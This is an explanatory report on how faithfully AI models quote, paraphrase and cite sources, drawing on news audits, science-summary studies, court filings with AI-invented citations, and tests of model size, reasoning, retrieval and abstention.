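The best models of 2026 can copy a passage from a supplied document almost perfectly. In a September test, every quotation from Claude Opus 5 appeared in the section it cited, allowing for formatting and marked omissions, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent of the model's claims. Only two audits have examined quotations in news answers, six months apart, and they counted different things. Summaries of scientific papers became less exact in several families of models between 2023 and early 2025.

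### How to check a quotation

In its December 2024 audit of news answers, the BBC caught Perplexity altering a statement that the family of the singer Liam Payne made after his death. Both versions begin "We are heartbroken", then differ in three places:

| BBC article | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Liam will forever live in our hearts" | "Liam will live forever in our hearts" |
| "we'll remember him" | "we'll always remember him" |
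| "kind, funny and brave soul" | "kind, loving, and brave soul" |

A checker can find the alteration in four steps:

1. Normalize both texts. The program puts them in lower case and strips out punctuation and extra spaces, so that a stray comma doesn't count as an error.
2. Look for an exact match. The article doesn't contain Perplexity's 22 words in that order.
3. Look for an approximate match. The closest passage has 21 words, and four word changes turn it into Perplexity's version. Moving "forever" takes two (a deletion and an insertion), adding "always" takes one, and replacing "funny" takes one. The similarity is 1 − 4/22, or 82 percent.
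4. Check the speaker and the context. The family did make a statement about Payne's death, so the attribution is correct.

The result is a real quotation with altered wording. The family called Payne funny, and a reader of Perplexity's answer wouldn't know it.

Similarity measures wording, which can be a poor guide to meaning. In an example from EBU and BBC, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation". The article's words were "savage pay cuts" and "with no mitigation". The meaning is nearly the same, but the method above gives a similarity of only 44 percent. Deleting "not" from a ten-word sentence reverses its meaning but leaves a similarity of 90 percent. A checker that accepts anything above 80 percent as a match would therefore flag Graham's quotation as invented and accept the sentence with the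 missing "not".

What counts as a match can also change a score substantially. *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers about veterinary medicine, found that 80 percent of GPT-5.4's quoted excerpts matched the source exactly. The share rose to 93 percent when the checker allowed ellipses and accepted a match on any line of the source.

Some quotations pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited page made clear that Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it. Perplexity quoted a police source on the death of the broadcaster Michael Mosley, but the words came from a different BBC article from the one it cited. That quotation would be classed as absent if a checker searched only the cited page, but as a bad link if it searched the whole site.

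### Copying a passage by its position

A model can't alter a quotation if ordinary software inserts the words. The software divides the source into numbered sentences, the model outputs a number, and the software replaces the number with the stored sentence. For the Eiffel Tower leaflet, the model would output "5", and Claire Morel's remark about the ironwork would appear exactly as printed. Anthropic's citations feature, released in January 2025, works in roughly this way. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, wrote its quotations one token at a time, while software blocked any token that didn't continue a passage in the source.

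Systems that answer only with quotations still have to choose the right passage. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages copied from them. They compared the words that different models selected with those that researchers had marked as relevant. A small model trained for the task did best, with an F1 score of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best general language model. The quotations are exact, but they include many words that an expert would not have picked.

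Copying also can't stop a model from misattributing a quotation, leaving out a qualification in the next sentence, or attaching a real quotation to a claim it doesn't support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how common the last failure is. They gave fourteen models 222 questions and the same sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, and a judge model that saw only the question, the claim and its quotations decided whether the quotations supported the claim.

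| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
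| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |

For the last column, the researchers searched the same sections for quotations that would support the remaining claims. They found enough to raise Claude Opus 5 from 37 to 85 percent, so most of its claims did follow from the guidelines, and its main fault was quoting too little. A doctor who wanted to check an answer quickly would still have had to open the guideline for most claims.

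The three GPT mini models come closest here to showing a trend, because the same judge graded their answers to the same questions. Verbatim quoting went from rare in GPT-4.1 mini to nearly universal in GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.4 mini scored 18 points lower than GPT-5 mini on full support, but their figures in the last column are almost identical. The newer model seems to have quoted less of the evidence without claiming more than the source supported.

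### The dated measurements

| Date | Test | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | BBC | Altered or absent quotations, divided by responses that quote the BBC | 8 ÷ 62 = 13% |
| May and June 2025 | EBU and BBC | Responses with a direct quotation that have a significant problem with it | 12% of 1,053 |
| August 2026 | *VetScore* | Quoted excerpts with no exact match in the source | Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%, GPT-5.4 20%, Mistral Small 4 58% |
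| September 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Quotations that fail a check allowing for formatting and ellipses | Claude Opus 5 0%, Claude Sonnet 5 1%, Claude Haiku 4.5 31% |

These figures are too few and were measured too differently to show a trend. The BBC's summary presents its 13 percent as a share of quotations, but the figure is eight faulty quotations divided by 62 responses. If each response had two quotations, about 6 percent of quotations would be faulty. The sample is also small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23 percent. The second audit counted responses with significant problems only, so the 13 and 12 percent figures are not evidence that the accuracy of quotations stayed the same.

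The differences between assistants in the second audit are more informative. Gemini had significant quotation problems in 20 percent of its 290 responses with quotations, compared with 4 percent of Copilot's 190. Judging from the totals, the rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined was about 10 percent. Copilot also quoted least often, which gave it fewer chances to misquote.

The 2026 tests set an easier task, because the model is given the text and told to copy from it. A news assistant also has to find the page and decide whom to quote, so good scores on clinical guidelines are weak evidence of how exactly assistants quote news. In Forum AI's audit of May 2026, Claude still attributed another politician's words to a dead congressman.

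*VetScore* also sorted the mismatches by type, and tested its automatic sorter on 100 excerpts that didn't match the source. Of these, 37 differed only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases inside quotation marks, and 19 contained invented text. If that sample is typical, most mismatches are careless copying, and counting them all greatly overstates how often models make quotations up.

### Summaries that claim more than the study

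A paraphrase can use only true words and still go further than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

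- described a whole category of people or things instead of the ones studied
- reported a past result in the present tense
- recommended an action

For example, a trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two dose levels, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the dose levels, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

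Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had generalized conclusions. With a plain request for a summary, these are the shares of summaries that had one:

| Developer | Older models | Newer models, tested in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34%, GPT-4 Turbo 50% | ChatGPT-4o 65%, ChatGPT-4.5 41% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B 51% | Llama 3.3 70B 89% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40% |
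| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek 46% |

The Llama comparison is the best controlled, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran both models with the same access and the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They ran the older GPT and Claude models in this table through a programming interface and the newer ones through the public websites, where they couldn't set the temperature. This difference could affect the GPT and Claude comparisons, since a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent. Claude had the lowest rates throughout. Its rate doubled between Claude 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in the full statistical analysis no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts.

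Asking for accuracy often made the models overgeneralize more. When the request told them not to introduce inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's share of overgeneralized answers rose from 65 to 80 percent and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may partly explain why the models generalize, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, but their study doesn't test this.

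The measure is stricter than the everyday test of whether a source supports a claim. One summary counted as too broad because it said coffee "does not significantly increase" premature heartbeats, where the abstract said it "did not". Many readers would accept that change, though few would excuse leaving out the placebo and the 26 weeks. The study also stops at early 2025, so we can't use it to judge whether GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 overstates results as often.

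*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of AI search answers, grades each cited sentence on five levels instead of calling it supported or unsupported. The middle levels cover claims that drop an important qualifier, reverse the direction of a finding, or add a context that changes their meaning. Tracking each of these levels separately across model generations would show whether paraphrases are getting closer to their sources.

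### How often do people misstate a source?

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same 100 articles that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries had generalized conclusions about as often as the articles did. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds, but the ratio of frequencies is smaller. If 25 percent of expert summaries had such a conclusion, 62 percent of the models' would, or about two and a half times as many.

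Ordinary authors are less careful than those experts. In research on scholarly writing, a "quotation error" means that a cited article doesn't support the claim attached to it, whether or not the author used quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies of medical journals in a 2025 review and estimated that 17 percent of citations had such an error, about half of them serious. In the May 2026 test described earlier, 23 percent of the best research agent's cited claims were unsupported. The two figures come from different subjects and judges, but they suggest that comparisons between AI and people shouldn't assume that people cite perfectly.

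Lawyers were misquoting sources before ChatGPT. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran a checking program on excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and found more than ten human errors, mostly misspelt names and wrong numbers. One lawyer had quoted the phrase "so abstract and sweeping" from a ruling as "so theoretical and broad", the kind of substitution that people now blame on AI.

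### Errors in court filings

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He tags each entry with the type of error, including fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases. The database has grown from 116 entries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) to 2,203 in October 2026.

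Misrepresentation appeared alongside fabrication from the start. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case of June 2023 that made the problem famous, Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Some of Charlotin's later entries include no fabricated cases, such as a Vermont filing from November 2025 with one false quotation and a New York one with three misrepresented cases. But other entries from that month do include fabricated cases, so these few examples can't establish a trend.

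The totals don't establish a shift either. *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) looked at 719 entries up to December 2025 and found that fabricated citations were the most common type, with misrepresented precedents and false quotations also frequent. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026, 933 of the 2,203 entries, or 42 percent, involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for. Showing a shift would require publishing the same share for each year.

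Even a yearly split would need careful interpretation because, as with invented references in published papers, the count depends on how many people use AI and how many errors others catch, as well as on the models. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar association, gives 11 American entries for 2023, 37 for 2024 and 524 for 2025. Changes in the models could not plausibly explain the fourteenfold rise from 2024 to 2025.

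Courts are also more likely to catch some errors than others. A one-minute search can show that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read a ruling to see that a filing misrepresents it. Suppose 100 filings a year cite an invented case and another 100 only misrepresent a real one, and courts catch 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Misrepresentation then accounts for 20 percent of the recorded filings. If better checking lets courts catch 40 of the second group the next year, that share rises to 33 percent, although the number of filings with each error hasn't changed.

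Checking a brief before filing it has a similar effect, because it leaves the errors that are harder to spot. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000.

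About 60 percent of the American entries involve people without a lawyer, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). These filers often lack access to the paid databases where they could check a ruling, so the mix of errors would also change if their number grew. In most entries the court doesn't identify the AI tool, so the errors can't be sorted by model generation.

A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues avoided these problems by putting questions to the tools directly. It found that legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real documents, hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. The study counted both false statements of law and citations that didn't support the answer as hallucinations. The tests were run in 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the problem has not gone away. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal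 court reviewed filings whose author had copied propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Has invention given way to misstatement?

Newer ChatGPT models hallucinate fewer legal citations than GPT-3.5 did, but the decline has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The rate fell from about 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to get right and harder to check. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on several other tests, so its results may not predict how later models perform.

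The study didn't count misrepresented rulings, but Demir tested one way they arise. Demir took passages in which a court cites a case, removed the court's summary of that case, and had models choose the right summary from a list or answer "none". On the 1,670 items where the list didn't include the right summary, GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, still picked a summary 86 percent of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 38 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the six generative models. Models thus still often cite real cases for the wrong point, though at least one newer model does so much less.

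Automatic checkers have improved at finding misstatements, but they remain better at finding inventions. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in legal excerpts and let models search legal databases for them. These are the shares that three of the checkers found:

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 100% | 94% |
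| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Quotation with a word or two changed | 95% | 79% | 72% |
| Misrepresented ruling | 83% | 60% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 19% | 4% |

GPT-5 caught more errors than Claude Opus 4.8, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8, which ran in different software, was right about three-quarters of the time when it flagged an error. Both miss some misrepresented rulings, so records that depend on such tools will undercount misstatements. As the tools improve, the undercount will shrink, and misstatements will appear to become more common.

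Misstatement can also become a larger share of errors without becoming more common. If a model's invented claims fall from 10 to 1 in every 1,000 while its misstated claims stay at 10, misstatement rises from half of its errors to 91 percent. Something like this has probably happened where models have access to their sources. Their references and quotations are now mostly real, but how well the sources support the claims has improved less. Apart from the science summaries, there is little evidence that misstatements have become more frequent, and the court record doesn't distinguish changes in the models from changes in which errors people catch.

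The ChatGPT drafts from the study by Liu and colleagues could settle whether quotations and paraphrases are becoming more exact in law. Lawyers would check a sample of citations from each of the eight models against the cited rulings, without knowing which model wrote each citation, and count invented cases, false quotations and misrepresented rulings separately.

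## Do larger models and longer reasoning make answers more faithful?

Larger models usually report a supplied text more accurately than small ones, but most of the improvement comes in the step up from very small models. Extra reasoning tends to help when the answer is in the text, but when the model has to answer from memory, it often leads to more wrong answers because the model attempts questions it would otherwise have declined.

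### Four changes at once

A new generation can differ from the old one in four ways:

- the number of parameters
- the text and computing power used in training
- post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions
- how much the model reasons before it answers

Model size, reasoning and training could each have contributed to GPT-5's 24-point lead over GPT-4.1 on FACTS, which tests answers based on documents. GPT-5 reasons before answering and GPT-4.1 doesn't, but OpenAI also trained GPT-5 differently and hasn't published the size of either model. These factors can also have opposite effects. A larger model might understand documents better, while its post-training makes it add more claims that aren't in them.

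Researchers can isolate some of these causes in open models. They study size by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, and post-training by comparing a model before and after it, as Naboulsi did for invented citations. Many recent models also let testers turn reasoning on or off without changing anything else. Training data is the hardest to isolate, because researchers would have to train a large model twice on different data.

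### What size adds

A small model may attach a date to the wrong event, mix up two people or ignore an instruction to use only the document. Larger models should make these mistakes less often, and in HalluHard's long conversations they failed less often than smaller models from the same family.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, tested this on nine open models with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters. Each model received short lists of facts in the form "subject, relation, object" and had to write them out as sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers. A judge model, Kimi K3, rated faithfulness from 1 to 5:

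| Model size | English | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | 4.70 | 1.43 |

In English, large models scored only 0.03 points higher than medium ones. In Upper Sorbian, the gap between large and small models was very large, partly because the judge took off points for answers in the wrong language. But small models also made more errors in content, adding unsupported information in about 4 to 13 percent of their outputs, depending on the kind of facts, compared with less than 1 percent for large models.

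The gains also shrink within model families. The score for Google's Gemma 4 rose from 4.12 to 4.46 to 4.94 across three sizes, while Qwen3.5's rose only from 4.84 at 9 billion parameters to 4.90 at 122 billion. The larger Qwen model uses about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, which may be why it did little better than the smaller one.

There are two reasons to expect larger models to be less faithful. A larger model stores more facts that it could substitute for the source's, and it paraphrases and infers more fluently, which gives it more chances to depart from the text. *When Less is More* (2026) found both problems in an unusual setting, where one model compresses a text into a short numerical code and a second model reconstructs the text from it. In one example, the second model reconstructed "the white strawberry" as "the red strawberry".

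The researchers altered facts in the texts and asked questions about the reconstructions. In the Llama family, as the first model grew from 3 to 90 billion parameters, accuracy on the altered facts fell from 83 to 71 percent, and accuracy on relations, such as who did what to whom, fell from 82 to 64 percent. Meanwhile, the reconstructions became more similar to the originals word for word, so the usual similarity score did not reveal these errors.

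This is weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because the second model receives only what the first one kept, whereas a chatbot summarizing a document has the full text.

### When the source contradicts what the model remembers

Researchers can change a fact in a source to test whether a model's memory overrides it. If the Eiffel Tower leaflet gave the opening year as 1902 and the model still answered 1889, the answer would have come from memory.

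Longpre and colleagues, in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), made changes of this kind by replacing the answer in a passage with another name, date or place. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gives the formula for the usual measure:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substituted answer to 60 and some other answer to 20. Its ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent. The formula leaves out the other answers, so a model can have a low ratio and still make many errors that come from neither memory nor the passage.

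*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that seven models in the 2021 experiments answered from memory instead of from the text they were given about 47 percent of the time. Recent models do this much less often. Jeripity Venkata asked five of them 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by one sentence giving a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models answered before seeing the contradicting sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent.

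Jeripity Venkata attributes the high rate in 2021 to clumsy substitutions. On this account, a model is less likely to rely on a passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome but still mentions the Seine. That is plausible, but post-training has also changed since 2021, and the experiment used new one-sentence contexts instead of the old passages. Testing current models on the old passages would show how much each explanation contributes.

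Once they had given their own answers, all five models were also less likely to follow the false sentence when the subject's Wikipedia page had more readers. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 85 percent of the time for the least-read subjects and 54 percent for the most-read. People who want an answer from a document are therefore better off supplying it before they ask, especially on a well-known subject.

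Current models can also rely too much on the text. When Jeripity Venkata told them to use their own knowledge, they still followed a false sentence in the text between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models scored lower on every kind of task that needed knowledge when the text conflicted with their memory, whether they were supposed to use the text or their memory.

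#### Do bigger models resist the source more?

Larger models seem to give more faithful answers before post-training. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) put sentences like "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question and measured how much this raised the model's score for "Munich" as the next token. The model converts these raw scores into probabilities, and one extra point multiplies a token's odds by about 2.7 against a token whose score doesn't change.

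In the Cerebras-GPT family, the boost fell from 9.69 points at 111 million parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 16,000, to 2.30 points at 13 billion, which multiplies them by about 10. The larger Cerebras models also trained on more text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the boost also shrank with size in the Pythia family, whose models all trained on the same text.

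Kukreja and colleagues count this as progress because they want the model to answer "Berlin". For someone who asked for the document's version, it means larger models are harder to steer with a document. Meaningless context also swayed the larger models more. A stray word such as "Calculator" before the question gained 0.82 points in the smallest Cerebras model and 1.97 in the largest.

These models were not told to use the sentence and had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have had that training, and they nearly always follow a single contradicting sentence. The two experiments measured different things, but they suggest that post-training now affects this behaviour more than size does.

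Kochelka and colleagues included altered and fictional facts in their test and found almost no conflict with memorized facts in post-trained models of any size. Altering the facts lowered faithfulness by 0.02 points for large models, 0.05 for medium ones and 0.07 for small ones. The large models would have lost the most if stronger memories caused the errors, but they lost the least.

Even those small penalties may come from the judge, Kimi K3. Its scores were higher than human raters' by 0.35 points on true facts and by 0.16 on altered ones. That 0.19-point gap is about four times the overall penalty of 0.05. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the penalty for the same sentences was 0.18, which would have looked like good evidence that models resist false sources.

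This test also used obscure facts about Czech and Slovak life, so the models had few strong memories that conflicted with the text they were given. When a fact was famous, the models sometimes answered from memory instead. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true year, 1620.

### Why models guess

A model with neither a source nor a firm memory of the answer should abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing push it to guess instead.

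The first part of their argument concerns a model that has only learned to predict text. Imagine giving it a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and using its own probabilities to sort them. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two correction terms

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in the training text. A model that misclassifies 10 percent of such statements will therefore write errors at least about 20 percent of the time. For facts that follow no pattern, the paper derives a simpler floor on the error rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

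Post-training could remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. The second part of the argument is that this happens too little because most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

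p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. At 80 percent confidence, answering gains 0.2 points on average, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. More generally, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). OpenAI's September 2025 version of the paper printed a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust. They tried a simple way of reducing errors on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Their published scores imply these results under ordinary instructions:

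| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

Wrong answers fell by a third to two-thirds, but every model also got fewer questions right, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer versions lower. The models were also overconfident. When the question stated a penalty equivalent to 3 points, all four scored below zero without the double check. Kalai and colleagues point out that the models would have done better by never answering.

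### Do these limits apply when the source is supplied?

The minimum error rate for patternless facts doesn't apply when the model is given a document that contains the answer. The proof assumes that nothing in the question reveals the answer, as with a stranger's birthday. That assumption fails if the prompt includes a leaflet giving the tower's opening year, however rarely that year appeared in the training data.

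The general inequality still holds, but its right-hand side, the lower bound on errors, falls to about zero if a model can sort supported from unsupported claims almost perfectly by comparing them with the text. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the rate of faithfulness errors to level off above zero.

Errors can still come from poor reading. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts. The word was in the question, but the model processes text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better models and more reasoning can reduce this kind of error.

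The argument about grading applies more fully here. As OpenAI noted, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search doesn't find a certain answer. The FACTS document test also fails evasive answers, so a model that is unsure what the document says loses nothing by guessing.

### Knowledge and abstention in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge and guessing separately. The company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, without search or documents. It marks each answer correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted, and publishes three scores:

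accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate.

On 1 November 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra joined the list, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. The missing figures follow from the formulas:

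| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 7 percent of Carbon's. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

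A year earlier the companies' positions were almost reversed. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and suggested that Grok 4 led on accuracy because of its size, reportedly 3 trillion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro then beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points but still had a high hallucination rate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Knowledge may well depend on scale, but willingness to abstain can change within a year in either direction, which suggests that it depends on post-training.

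The best net score rose from 13 to 54 over that year. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. That change therefore can't explain the rise, and the best score would probably have risen more without it.

Leaderboards are also starting to count abstention, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. In the latest version of Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on this test contributes 10 percent and avoiding hallucination 5 percent, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. However, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly, because the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of declining it, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.11 because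 its hallucination rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32 to 22 ÷ 31. A penalty per wrong answer, as in the net score, avoids this problem.

### The same model with more or less reasoning

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without search and varied how long each model reasoned. Longer reasoning did little to improve most models' accuracy, and several gave more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

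Nearly all of the increase in errors came from questions the models had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, these questions accounted for 95 percent of the new errors. In one case, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 after making up supporting details. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93 percent of the cases where it stopped making an error, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

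Zhao and colleagues explain that reasoning can't add a fact the model never learned. They note that some reasoning can still be better than none, but that the benefit of adding more runs out. Turning reasoning on can also make some answers worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning and found questions that the models answered correctly only without it.

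When a model is given a document, the fact it needs is in the input, and more reasoning gives the model a chance to find and check it. This may be why GPT-5 got worse on SimpleQA with more reasoning but better on Vectara's short articles.

*HalluWorld* (2026) separates reading from inference. It tests models on described situations, asking some questions that careful reading can answer and others that require working out what would happen next. These are the error rates with reasoning off and on:

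| Model | Reading, off and on | Working out consequences, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8%, 1.1% | 19.7%, 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7%, 1.7% | 20.1%, 25.2% |

Reasoning cut reading errors by more than half but raised inference errors by about a quarter. The researchers suspect that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps. If the same holds for ordinary documents, reasoning should help most when the user asks the model to find or restate something, and could hurt when the user asks what the document implies.

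Training a model to reason can have different effects from letting it reason longer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that this training made models worse at abstaining when a question lacked necessary information. Turning reasoning off in such a model may not undo the damage, because the training changed its parameters. Comparisons between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore measure both effects together, while turning reasoning on and off in the same model measures only the effect of the reasoning.

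Reasoning also didn't make models less likely to rely on bad sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B sources with valid or impossible statistics. With reasoning on or off, the models relied on the impossible numbers almost exactly as much as the valid ones. More reasoning may therefore help a model report a source accurately without helping it detect when the source can't be right.

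## How much does retrieval help, and which errors does it introduce?

Search helps models correctly answer many questions they would otherwise get wrong, and small models gain the most. It does less to ensure that sources support the answers, because many models still answer when the search hasn't found the information needed.

### Three places where an answer can fail

Suppose someone asks a search assistant when the Eiffel Tower's permit ran out. The search may or may not return a page with the date. If it does, the model may report the date correctly or get it wrong. If it doesn't, the model may admit this or answer anyway. Three probabilities describe what can happen:

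- r, the chance that the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question
- u, the chance that the model uses them faithfully when they are enough
- a, the chance that the model abstains when they are not

The share of questions that get an unsupported answer is then

unsupported rate = r(1 − u) + (1 − r)(1 − a)

Take r = 0.8, u = 0.97 and a = 0.3. Out of 100 questions, 80 have good enough passages, and the model misuses 3 percent of those, which makes 2.4 unsupported answers. It also answers 70 percent of the other 20 questions, which adds 14. The total is 16.4 percent. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

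| Change | Unsupported rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16.4% |
| More faithful reading (u rises to 0.99) | 14.8% |
| Better search (r rises to 0.9) | 9.7% |
| More abstention (a rises to 0.8) | 6.4% |

Even if the model read its sources perfectly, 14 percent of the answers would be unsupported. But whether search or reading causes more of the unsupported answers depends on the starting values. If the search found enough information for 98 percent of questions, reading errors would cause about two-thirds of the unsupported answers.

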